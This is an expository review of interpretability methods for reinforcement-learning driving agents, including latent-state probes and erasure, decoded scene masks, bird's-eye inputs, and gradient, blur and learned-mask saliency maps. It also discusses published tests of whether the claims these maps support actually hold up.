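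The other test leaves the scene alone and erases the car's trace from the latent state. The engineer first trains a probe to predict whether there is a car ahead. A simple probe multiplies each number in the latent state by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the score $w \cdot z$. The engineer then subtracts from the latent state the part that produces this score:

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

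If the latent state were $(2, 1, 3)$ and the weights $(1, 1, 0)$, the original score would be 3. The formula gives $z' = (0.5, -0.5, 3)$, whose score is zero. The formula makes the score zero for every scene, so the probe always gives the same answer. The policy then receives $z'$ in place of $z$, and the engineer compares the resulting action with the original one.

The engineer can easily check the erasure by running the mask decoder on $z'$, which should produce the same mask without the green box. If the box is still there, information about the car remains in some other direction, and the engineer has to train a new probe and repeat the subtraction.

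The agent's filter uses new sensor images at every step, so it would soon detect the car again. The engineer therefore has to erase the car's trace at each step, just before the latent state reaches the policy. Erasing random directions of similar size is a useful control, because a policy may behave oddly on any latent state unlike those in its training.

The two tests tell more together than either does alone. Suppose the agent brakes behind a car that the mask shows correctly.

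| Car removed from the scene | Trace erased from the latent state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Braking stops | Braking stops | The policy brakes for the car and uses the information behind the green box |
| Braking stops | Braking continues | The policy brakes for the car but uses other information about it |
| Braking continues | Braking continues | The policy brakes for something else, or has a second sufficient reason |
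| Braking continues | Braking stops | The erasure has damaged something besides the car's trace |

If braking stops only when the car leaves the scene, the mask was correct and the agent did respond to the car, but the mask did not show the information the policy acted on. Watching masks during normal driving would never reveal this. Chen and colleagues report neither test.

### Does learning to draw the scene change the driving?

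In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect evidence that a policy can use what a decoder trains the network to represent. They used RL to train three agents in CARLA, on streets without other traffic, and gave all three route commands such as "turn left".

The first agent took camera images as input. The second also took camera images, but learned to produce a segmentation as well, which assigns each pixel of the camera view to a category such as road or lane marking. The third received the simulator's perfect segmentation as input. In the second agent, most of the image network serves both tasks, and separate final blocks lead to the driving command and the segmentation. Chen and colleagues' agent is split in the same way, but the second agent draws the scene from the driver's viewpoint.

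Carton and colleagues then gave the agents wrong commands at junctions, telling them either to take a road that did not exist or to keep following the lane. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

| Agent | Normal drives completed, training town | Normal drives completed, new town | Unsafe runs with wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|
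| Camera images | 82% | 49% | 16 of 60 |
| Camera images, with segmentation as an extra output | 90% | 78% | 3 of 60 |
| Perfect segmentation as input | 100% | 100% | 35 of 60 |

At junctions with no road straight ahead, the agent with segmentation as an extra output turned left or right safely in all 20 runs, even when commanded to go straight. It evidently gave the visible road priority over the command. Carton and colleagues believe that learning to segment the scene helped the agent connect objects in the image with the reward. The camera-only agent's image network had also learned segmentation, but only before RL began, so the benefit may come from continuing to train on segmentation during RL.

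The comparison used one agent of each type and ten runs for each kind of junction and command. The mask decoder that Gao and colleagues added to DreamerV2 made no significant difference to its reward, perhaps because DreamerV2 already had to rebuild the camera images. Even if a decoder improves the features that a policy uses, this doesn't show that the policy used a particular car in the mask. Showing that still requires removing the car or erasing its trace.

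### When the mask is the input

Some RL agents, including CaRL, take the mask as their input, so they compute their actions from it. The best known is Roach, which Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained by RL in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* so that camera-based agents could learn by imitating it. The simulator draws Roach's bird's-eye image from its own records, with most of the same layers as CaRL's. Red lights appear brightest, then yellow, then green. As in CaRL, the network merges the image with a few measurements of the car's own state into a latent state, from which the policy computes the action.

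Roach takes the mask as input, which makes interventions much easier. An engineer can erase one vehicle's box from every image in the short history that Roach receives, run the policy again and see whether the braking changes, without training a probe. The same edit to Chen and colleagues' decoded mask would have no effect on the car.

With a mask input, we can also be sure that a car outside the image did not influence the action, provided nothing else in the input depends on that car. Roach's image extends 30 metres ahead, 8 metres behind and 19 metres to each side. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies with this view committed many infractions because fast cars appeared in it too late. Other traffic in their tests drove at up to 80 km/h, and at that speed a car approaching from the side covers 19 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. If Roach's policy fails to react to a car that is still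 outside the image, the cause is the image's limited range. CaRL's image extends 78 metres ahead, 50 metres behind and 64 metres to each side, which gives the agent about 2.9 seconds of warning in the same situation.

Delavari and colleagues write that bird's-eye inputs make policy learning more interpretable and robust. These inputs do show what information the policy receives, but not how the policy's two million parameters turn that information into steering.

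The route layer is a good example. When Jaeger and colleagues suspected their agent of steering by the drawn route instead of the lane markings, both were plainly visible in the input. One clue was in the driving record, which had no route deviations at all. They note that imitation-trained models with a similar shortcut show the same perfect record. Their new input, which let the agent choose its own lanes, had mixed effects on driving:

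| | Roach-style input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Route drawn | Everywhere | Only inside intersections |
| Scale | 5 pixels per metre | 2 pixels per metre |
| Vehicle collisions | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Route deviations | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Route completed | 94% | 63% |
| Driving score | 41 | 31 |

Jaeger and colleagues credit the drop in collisions both to the agent's freedom to choose its lane and to its seeing other vehicles earlier. Separating the two effects would require two more agents, one with the wide view and the full route and another with the narrow view and the partial route. The low driving score rose to 64 in the final CaRL agent, which had 30 times as much training experience and larger training batches, although it still misses highway exits.

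An engineer could also test a trained agent for the shortcut directly by shifting the drawn route half a lane to the left and leaving the road and markings where they are. If the car moves left with the route, it is steering by the route layer. Jaeger and colleagues report no such test.

Carton and colleagues' third agent had a similar hidden rule. With a perfect segmentation as input, it completed every normal drive but did worst of the three when the commands were wrong. Carton and colleagues suggest that it had learned to begin turning as commanded and then correct its path using the lines of the road it was joining. When the command pointed to a road that did not exist, it would have had no lines to use. The agents with camera inputs had trained on images in which blur or rain sometimes hid the lines, so they may have learned to use the pavement as well. Carton and colleagues propose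 to test this by training the segmentation agent with some layers randomly removed. Neither the agent's input, which was accurate throughout, nor its perfect score on normal drives revealed the problem.

Parts of the driving rule may also be built into the image. In Roach's input, a stop sign appears as a bright patch when the car comes near and disappears once the car has made a full stop. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way so that the network would not need to remember having stopped. The policy can simply wait while the patch is there. Someone who saw Roach stop, wait and drive on might think it remembered stopping, when the simulator had kept track of that.

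The mask is rarely the agent's only input either. The agent in *DriveVLM-RL* also receives the next 15 points of its route as a list of coordinates, two metres apart. If an engineer erased the road from the mask, this list would stay the same, and a policy that steered by the list would steer as before. The unchanged steering would show only that the agent did not get the route from the mask, since it could still be using the route from the list.

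An object can be present in the input and still be hard for the network to use. Jaeger and colleagues report that CaRL has particular trouble with pedestrians in nuPlan, and they suspect this is because pedestrians are small and move flexibly. At two pixels per metre, a person half a metre wide is about one pixel across. The mask still contains the pedestrian, so checking the input would not reveal the problem.

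### Using a mask to locate perception failures

A decoded mask can still help an engineer find out where a failure began. Chen and colleagues used it this way on the two collisions they examined. If the mask shows the other vehicle in the right place just before a crash, the latent state probably contained its position, and the policy is the most likely cause. If the vehicle is missing, the engineer has reason to examine the sensors and the filter. This works even though the mask has no influence on the action, because it depends only on what the latent state contains.

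Whether a vehicle missing from the mask points to a perception failure depends on how reliably the decoder draws what the latent state contains. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 vehicles and its latent state has lost 50 of them. A good decoder might omit 2 per cent of the other 950, or 19 vehicles. The masks would then be missing 69 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those would be real perception failures. If the decoder omitted 20 per cent of the 950, the masks would be missing 240 vehicles, and only about a fifth would be perception failures. An engineer who found a vehicle missing before a crash would then probably be wrong to blame perception, though it would be a reasonable suspicion with the better decoder.

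Chen and colleagues' average error of 0.032 can't tell us which case we are in. They don't state how much road a pixel of the mask covers, but half a metre is a reasonable assumption. CaRL's input uses that scale, and a 64-pixel mask would then span 32 metres, the same as the default lidar image in CarDreamer, another toolkit for training agents in CARLA. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide has an area of 9 square metres, while a pixel covers a quarter of a square metre. The car therefore fills about 36 of the 4,096 pixels. If the decoder leaves it out and gets every colour value in those pixels completely wrong, the error for that frame rises by

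$$\frac{36}{4096} \approx 0.009.$$

The decoder could omit three such cars from every frame, for a penalty of 0.026, and stay within the reported average if the rest of the mask were nearly perfect.

The result depends heavily on the assumed scale. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (2020) uses bird's-eye images with pixels about a quarter of a metre wide. At that scale, the car would fill 144 pixels and add as much as 0.035 to the error, which is more than the average error. The mask would span only 16 metres, though. Moving cars also fill more of the mask than parked ones because it includes their past positions.

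A better measure would distinguish a parked car at the edge of the mask from one about to cross the agent's path. A count of missed objects can do this by weighting each object by the danger it poses:

$$M = \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $u_j$ is 1 if the mask lacks object $j$ and 0 if it shows it, and $w_j$ is the object's weight. One possible weight is 1 divided by the number of seconds until a collision if both vehicles keep their present course. Suppose one of six equally sized vehicles is two seconds from a collision and the other five are ten seconds away. The near vehicle has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1, so the weights add up to 1. A decoder that omits only the near vehicle has a weighted miss rate of 50 per cent, and one that omits only one of the others has a rate of 10 per cent. The pixel error could be the same for both decoders.

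The count also needs a rule for misplaced vehicles, for example that a drawn box must overlap the true one by at least half. A decoder that shifts a vehicle out of the agent's lane, as in Chen and colleagues' second collision, would then probably count as missing it. A separate count of drawn boxes that match no real vehicle would identify decoders that draw cars wherever cars usually are.

A miss rate counts both vehicles that the latent state has lost and vehicles that the decoder has failed to draw. To separate them, an engineer could train a second decoder solely to find vehicles from the same latent states. If it found the vehicle missing from the mask in Chen and colleagues' first collision, the latent state would have contained that information despite the low-resolution sensors and the filter, and the engineer would have to look for the fault in the policy.

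## How do saliency maps show what an agent responds to?

Unlike a decoded mask, a saliency map shows what affects an output, such as the steering command or a Q-value. Researchers can make one for an already trained agent without a decoder.

Every saliency map gives a number to each part of the input, but the number's meaning depends on the method. Some methods measure the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while others measure the effect of blurring a whole patch. Others mark the pixels the agent needs to act as before. Two methods can therefore produce different maps of the same agent at the same moment, even when both are calculated correctly.

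According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers in RL typically make saliency maps of a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Several of the driving-agent studies did only this, while others also tested what their maps seemed to show.

### The effect of a tiny change

The simplest map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. For an output $f$ and a pixel $s_i$, the score is

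$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i}\right|.$$

In a gradient map, a pixel scores 0.2 if brightening it by 0.01 shifts the steering by 0.002. The scores are calculated backwards from the network's output, as in training. A single pass scores every pixel, so gradient maps are very fast to make.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Carl-Lead*, made gradient maps of an RL agent that drives through CARLA intersections without traffic lights. The agent receives top-down images that combine lidar points with a road map, three of them covering the last second. It then chooses a target speed of 0, 10, 20 or 30 km/h, whichever has the highest Q-value. A conventional controller does the steering, so a map of this network can only help explain the car's speed. Cai and colleagues computed the gradient of the highest Q-value:

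$$S = \left|\nabla_s Q(s, a^*)\right|, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Cai and colleagues show maps for three moments of one left turn at a T-junction. At the first two, the agent is driving slowly because of other vehicles, and the highest scores are around those vehicles. At the third, 2.3 seconds in, the way is clear, the agent accelerates, and the high scores are scattered along the road ahead. They conclude that the agent has learned to pay attention to its surroundings in a reasonable way. They did not test this, for example by removing a vehicle and checking whether the agent chose a different speed.

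Their choice of output also makes the maps harder to interpret. The network builds each Q-value from two parts,

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big),$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the situation and $A$ the advantage of each speed over the others. A lorry that makes the whole junction more dangerous could lower $V$, and with it all four Q-values, by the same amount. It would appear on the map even if the agent would have chosen the same speed without it. The gradient of the difference between the two highest Q-values would be a better guide to the choice, because $V$ cancels out.

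Gradients can also understate an object's influence, whichever output they are computed for. If an agent is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, making the pedestrian slightly fainter leaves the brake fully on. The gradient is therefore close to zero and the pedestrian hardly appears on the map, even though the agent might release the brake if the pedestrian were gone.

### Blurring one patch at a time

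A larger change avoids some of this problem. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the image, ran the network again and measured how much the output changed. They made the altered image $I'$ by mixing the original $I$ with a blurred copy:

$$I' = (1 - M)\odot I + M \odot \text{blur}(I).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. $M$ is highest at the centre of the patch and fades towards zero around it, so the rest of the image stays sharp. The score of the patch is

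$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I')\right\rVert^2,$$

half the sum of the squared changes in the policy's outputs. For an agent that learns Q-values, the score can instead be the change in the Q-value of the chosen action.

In an example with invented numbers, a driving agent approaches a crossing and outputs a steering value of 0.02 and a pedal value of −0.60, where −1 is full braking and 1 is full throttle. An engineer blurs four patches of the input image, one at a time.

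| Blurred patch | Steering | Pedal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −0.60 | – |
| Pedestrian | 0.02 | −0.10 | ½ × 0.50² = 0.125 |
| Traffic light | 0.02 | −0.50 | ½ × 0.10² = 0.005 |
| Kerb | 0.12 | −0.60 | ½ × 0.10² = 0.005 |
| Sky | 0.02 | −0.60 | 0 |

The pedestrian rightly dominates the map, because blurring the pedestrian removes most of the braking. The traffic light has a fifth of the pedestrian's effect on the pedal, but its score is only a twenty-fifth as high because the formula squares the changes, so it might look irrelevant on a heat map. The light and the kerb have the same score, although the light affects braking and the kerb affects steering. The score also doesn't show the direction of the change, so an object that makes the agent brake can look the same as one that makes it accelerate. Separate maps for steering and pedal, with plus and minus signs, would show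 which control changed and in which direction.

Blurring also has little effect on an area that is already uniform, such as the side of a white lorry, so the middle of the lorry would get a low score even if the agent relied on it. An engineer could cover that area with a grey square instead, but the network might then respond to the square itself.

The method is slow because the network has to run again for every patch. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) explains that the program can save time by blurring around only one pixel in every few and interpolating the scores between them.

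### Kerbs, tree lines and shadows

Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, uses gradients too, but takes them with respect to patterns that the network has already extracted from the image. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, which are small grids showing where in the image a particular pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly each feature map $A^k$ affects an output $a$, by averaging the gradient over the map's $Z$ cells:

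$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial a}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps, weighted by these numbers, and sets negative results to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, applied Guided Grad-CAM to an RL agent that races alone against the clock. On each of three tracks, the agent set faster laps than any of more than 130,000 human players. Its last convolutional layer reduces a 64 by 64 pixel image to grids of four by four cells, so each cell covers roughly 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate a kerb from the grass beside it. To add finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and again keeps only positive values.

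Vasco and colleagues use saliency maps to explain the agent's steering. On long straights the maps highlight distant features such as the horizon and the tree line, and in tight bends they highlight the nearby kerbs. The researchers compare this to human drivers, who look far ahead on straights and towards the inside of bends.

Keeping only positive values makes sense in image recognition, where the aim is usually to find evidence for a class such as "cat". But positive and negative steering outputs mean turning in opposite directions, so a map of positive influences can omit whatever pushes the steering the other way, which could be just as important in a bend.

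Vasco and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels matter by blacking them out. The agent drove much worse, although these pixels make up at most about 5 per cent of the image. It could still complete laps when they blacked out 10 per cent of the pixels at random.

Vasco and colleagues also investigated why the maps often highlighted the rear-view mirror at the top of the image. They suspected that the agent was using the view behind the car to work out where it was on the track. To find out whether the mirror was essential, they trained new agents with that part of the image blacked out, and these still consistently beat the fastest human lap. They conclude that the attention to the mirror is a by-product of training on a track that never changes. The result shows that an agent can learn to drive this well without the mirror, but not how much the original agent relied on it. They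 could have tested that by blacking out the mirror for the original agent.

Lee and colleagues used a different method, integrated gradients, on their agent that races against other cars. This method addresses the problem of the agent that is already braking as hard as it can. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ that contains little information, changes it step by step into the real image $x$, and averages the gradients along the way. Lee and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 20 steps, so the score of a pixel is approximately

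$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{20}(x - x')\Big).$$

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a pedestrian's visibility is a single input that runs from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (fully sharp), and braking rises steadily from 0 to its maximum of 1 as visibility goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays there. The gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, including at full visibility, so its average is 1. Multiplying this by the change in visibility, also 1, gives the pedestrian a score of 1, which correctly accounts for all of the braking.

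The maps from Lee and colleagues cover a short stretch of the Spa track. When opponents are close, the maps mostly highlight the lower parts and shadows of their cars. On straight sections, they highlight tree lines, the skyline and the point where the track vanishes into the distance. They highlight lane markings only occasionally. Because the agent has a memory, Lee and colleagues also traced the final action back through earlier images and found that opponents visible in those images contributed to it.

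They interpret the highlighted shadows and lower bodies as the agent looking for a chance to overtake. But the map only shows that these pixels affect the action. An agent that used shadows to judge distance and avoid a collision could produce the same map.

The blurred baseline may also have influenced the result. The formula multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the real pixel and its blurred version. This difference is almost zero in the middle of a clear sky or a smooth road, however the network uses those pixels, and large at sharp edges such as tree lines, skylines and the dark shadow under a car. The agent may well use these edges, but the method would bias any agent's map toward them and away from plain surfaces.

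Lee and colleagues didn't test their own maps. They cite an earlier finding by Vasco and colleagues that the pixels a map highlights are crucial for driving. That finding came from a different type of map and a different agent, which had no memory and no opponents, so it only weakly supports the new maps.

### Masks that keep only what the agent needs

Another approach is to train a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing what the agent does. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to an RL agent in Duckietown, a simulator in which a small robot car follows the lanes of a toy town. The second network assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1, with low values for pixels the agent doesn't appear to need. Multiplying the image by these values darkens those pixels. Shi and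 colleagues call the set of values an attention mask, but it is separate from the attention weights that some driving networks compute when choosing an action.

For each image $s$ with mask $m$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi(m \odot s) - \pi(s)\right\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term is small if the agent acts the same on the masked image as on the full one. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises every pixel that stays visible. A larger $\alpha$ makes the mask hide more. The agent stays fixed while the mask network learns from 50,000 examples of the agent's driving.

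The resulting masks keep the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle. As Shi and colleagues increased $\alpha$, the distant parts of the lines disappeared before the nearby ones, and the outer sides before the inner sides. The researchers consider the parts that lasted longest the most important to the agent.

The method can miss dark objects. Multiplying a black pixel by zero leaves it black, so the mask can mark a black object as unnecessary even though it is still visible in the masked image. Shi and colleagues had to lighten the images from the Atari game *Tennis* first because an important feature is black. Black cars and shadows could cause the same problem in driving scenes.

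Shi and colleagues tested whether the masks keep enough information by having the agent drive with the masked images. It earned more reward than with the full images on nine of ten Duckietown maps. They also compared methods on *Enduro*, an Atari racing game, by training new agents on only the pixels each method selected. Agents with the learned masks scored 2,755 on average, compared with 1,741 for blur-based maps and 820 for gradient maps.

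The agent did better with masked images, which is good for driving but complicates the explanation. If the mask had preserved the agent's actions exactly, the reward would have been the same. The improvement suggests that the background was affecting the agent in the full images. The mask removes that influence, which an engineer looking for dangerous distractions would want to see.

In some unfamiliar places the masks do highlight the background. On two maps the agent came to a left turn beside grass and a lake, a situation it had never met in training. The mask gradually shifted from the white line to the lake and the grass, and the agent got stuck. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to this "attention shift". However, the mask network probably learned only from driving on the original training map, so the situation was unfamiliar to it too. The mask may have moved to the lake because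 the mask network had failed, whether or not the agent was responding to the lake.

#### Matching the reward instead of the action

Yang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a mask should preserve the agent's reward instead of its exact actions. Their example is an agent that avoids an oncoming car by moving left. Moving by 0.12 or 0.15 earns the same reward, but a mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may keep details irrelevant to avoiding the car.

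Their mask network therefore maximises

$$-D\Big(R\big(s, \pi(s)\big),\ R\big(s, \pi(m \odot s)\big)\Big) - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $R$ is the reward for an action and $D$ measures the difference between the two rewards. The simulator calculates the reward in a way that the mask network can't trace backwards, so gradients cannot pass through it. Yang and colleagues solve this by training the mask network with RL as well, using the match between the two rewards as its own reward.

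In Duckietown, the masks that preserve actions keep all three road lines: white on the left, yellow in the middle and white on the right. The masks that preserve reward mostly keep only the right white line, and keep the left one when no other line is in view. Yang and colleagues point out that the road has a constant width, so the right line is enough to work out where the others are.

They then removed each line from the simulated road and let the original agent drive. It drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line. These results support the reward-based mask as a guide to what the agent needs to drive well. They also cast doubt on a score that Shi and colleagues used for their masks, because that score counted the yellow line as one of the "true" features a good mask should cover.

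Yang and colleagues call the yellow line redundant and its appearance in the other masks "fake attention". However, when the yellow line was missing, the agent's actions on masked images matched its actions on full images less closely, and when they added two more yellow lines, the match improved. They conclude that the line helps to reproduce the agent's exact position and steering. If so, it influences the agent's actions, but in a way that barely affects the reward.

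Which mask is more useful therefore depends on the question. An engineer who wants to predict the car's exact steering needs the mask that preserves actions, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The reward-based mask shows what the agent needs to keep earning reward, so its quality depends on the reward formula. If the formula does not penalize passing close to a cyclist, the mask could leave out something that makes the car do so.

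The basic version also compares rewards over only a single step, but a bad action may not reduce the reward until much later. Yang and colleagues made another version that compares rewards over ten steps. Its masks still highlight the white lines, but further ahead.

### Training a policy to have clearer maps

Blur-based maps are usually easier to interpret than gradient maps, but they take too long to display in a moving car. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, measured the difference with an RL agent that drives on a highway in CARLA. A blur-based map took 0.97 seconds on their graphics card, while a new camera image arrived every 0.05 seconds. The delay in frames was

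$$\frac{0.97}{0.05} \approx 19.4.$$

By the time a map was ready, 19 newer images had arrived, and a car at 100 km/h would have covered 27 metres. A gradient map took 0.0021 seconds, about 4 per cent of the time between two images, but the agent's gradient maps were noisy and showed much the same patch in the centre of every image.

The delay matters only for a live display. After a crash, an engineer can replay the recording and take as long as needed over each map.

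Xing and colleagues wanted maps with the speed of gradients and the clarity of blurring, so they trained a new policy. First they made blur-based maps of the original policy for 2,500 moments of driving. They then trained a second network, starting from random numbers, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(B_i^{\text{old}} \le 0.1\big)\, G_i^{\text{new}} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}\big),$$

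averaged over many situations. $B_i^{\text{old}}$ is the score of pixel $i$ in the original policy's blur-based map and $G_i^{\text{new}}$ is its score in the new policy's gradient map, both scaled so that the highest score in a map is 1. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If blurring around a pixel had less than about a tenth of the greatest effect on the old policy, training therefore pushes the new policy's gradient there towards zero. It leaves the gradients of the other pixels alone.

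The second term is policy distillation, which trains the new policy to give each action about the same probability as the old policy did. Without this term, the new policy could get a perfectly clean map by ignoring the image.

In CARLA, the new policy drove about as well as the original. Its gradient maps highlight nearby vehicles and sometimes the kerb, much like the original's blur-based maps. Xing and colleagues judged these maps by eye. They scored maps only on a simple game in which a red agent must fetch a green object on an eight-by-eight grid. They counted the agent and the object as important and the empty squares as unimportant. On a scale where 1 means every important area outranks every unimportant one, the original policy's gradient maps scored 0.840, its blur-based maps 0.989 and the new policy's gradient maps 0.997.

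The cleaner maps reflect a real change in the network. Xing and colleagues attacked both policies with small image changes designed to mislead them. The new policy was much more robust in both the grid game and CARLA, as one would expect if training had made it less sensitive to irrelevant pixels. Distillation alone improved robustness only slightly.

But the clean map describes the distilled policy and may be wrong about the original. Distillation matches the actions of the two policies, and two networks can choose the same action in response to different features of the image. The original might slow down when the car ahead shows its brake lights, and the distilled policy when that car grows larger in the image. They would behave alike in ordinary traffic but differently behind a car with broken brake lights. If the distilled policy will drive the car, the clean map at least describes the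 right network. An engineer who has to explain a crash caused by the original policy should compute the slower map from that policy.

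## Do saliency maps pass tests against behaviour?

Researchers usually publish a saliency map with a claim about behaviour, for example that the agent is looking for a chance to overtake. A person infers this claim from the map and the agent's behaviour, and it can be wrong even if every score on the map is correct.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers test the claims they base on saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about RL agents, and these made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. They supported only 3 of the claims with further experimental evidence. In one case, the maps suggested that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised its route. The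 researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

Most of the claims are about Atari games, which, according to Saulières, have been used in most saliency experiments on RL agents. A few are about driving games. One group wrote that an agent playing the racing game *Enduro* recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and got ready for a head start, but ran no experiment to check this. Other claims are hard to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a claim that an agent playing a submarine game had a diver "misunderstood as an enemy". It is unclear what observation could show that it hadn't.

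### Three ways to change a scene

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch of the image is a distortion, and most saliency methods work this way.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under test. Moving a whole wall of bricks sideways leaves a gap in the wall intact.
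- A "fat-hand" intervention also changes something else that matters. If an engineer removes a parked van to see whether the agent was responding to it, and the van had been hiding a pedestrian, the test has changed two things at once.

They argue that claims about objects and strategies need the second kind. For this they used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a program set every object's position. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. For each altered scene, they made gradient maps, blur-based maps and maps made by covering one whole object at a time.

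They also state each claim in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, *therefore* the agent has learned a certain representation, *resulting in* a certain behaviour. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the objects move.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once there is a gap through the wall, the ball can get behind the wall and clear many bricks from above. A well-known claim is that RL agents learn to aim at this "tunnel", and saliency maps do highlight it.

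If the claim is right, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the presence of a tunnel did not explain it.

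This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong. The agent may have learned to aim at gaps in only one part of the wall, and a faithful map of that agent would change in the same way. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* raises this problem for the whole procedure, since a claim may fail because the map is wrong or because the person misinterpreted it.

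### Two tests in Amidar

*Amidar* is a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent was using the score to track its place on its usual route. They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000.

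All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the maps had correctly picked out something the agent used. But none of the changes much affected how salient the score was. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27 for the object-based maps. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, while its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Whichever is right, even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation, so someone watching the maps could not have told an agent that was coping from one that was about to fail.

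The other hypothesis was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or further away. The object-based maps showed almost no relation in either case. In the blur-based maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied during play, such as where in the maze the encounters took place, may have produced the original pattern.

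Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means. They add that their procedure would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory, which include many driving agents.

### Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

A more basic check, which needs no hypothesis about behaviour, is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer back, and make a new map after each step. The network loses what it learned as its weights are replaced, so the maps should come to look very different. If they don't, the method is mostly showing properties of the image.

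Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018. They found that Guided Grad-CAM and a related method, guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, produced similar maps after randomisation. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which find outlines in any picture without learning anything. Vasco and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM on their racing agent, so the result casts some doubt on their maps. Blacking out the highlighted pixels made that agent drive much worse, but a map that only picked out edges might pass this test too, because the edges of the road probably matter to any racing agent.

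Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, dispute that the comparison with edge detectors holds for RL agents. They applied six gradient-based methods to agents playing *Breakout* and *Seaquest*. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps, which changed with how well the agent had trained. The researchers judged this by eye, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison with randomised networks.

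Their best evidence comes from debugging. One of their agents was scoring over 3,000 points in *Seaquest* and showed no sign of a fault in its score. The maps for the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation were strong but chaotic, which led the researchers to two programming errors in that part. Another agent's maps had strong gradients around fish at one depth and hardly any around fish at other depths. The agent had learned to stay at that depth and shoot sideways, which would probably fail if the fish moved differently.

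Rosynski and colleagues also expected Grad-CAM to highlight the particular fish that the agent was about to chase or avoid, but they found no sign of this. They found that Guided Grad-CAM was very unstable and provided no information beyond what the simpler methods had shown. The maps could therefore help an engineer find a broken network, but not explain an individual action.

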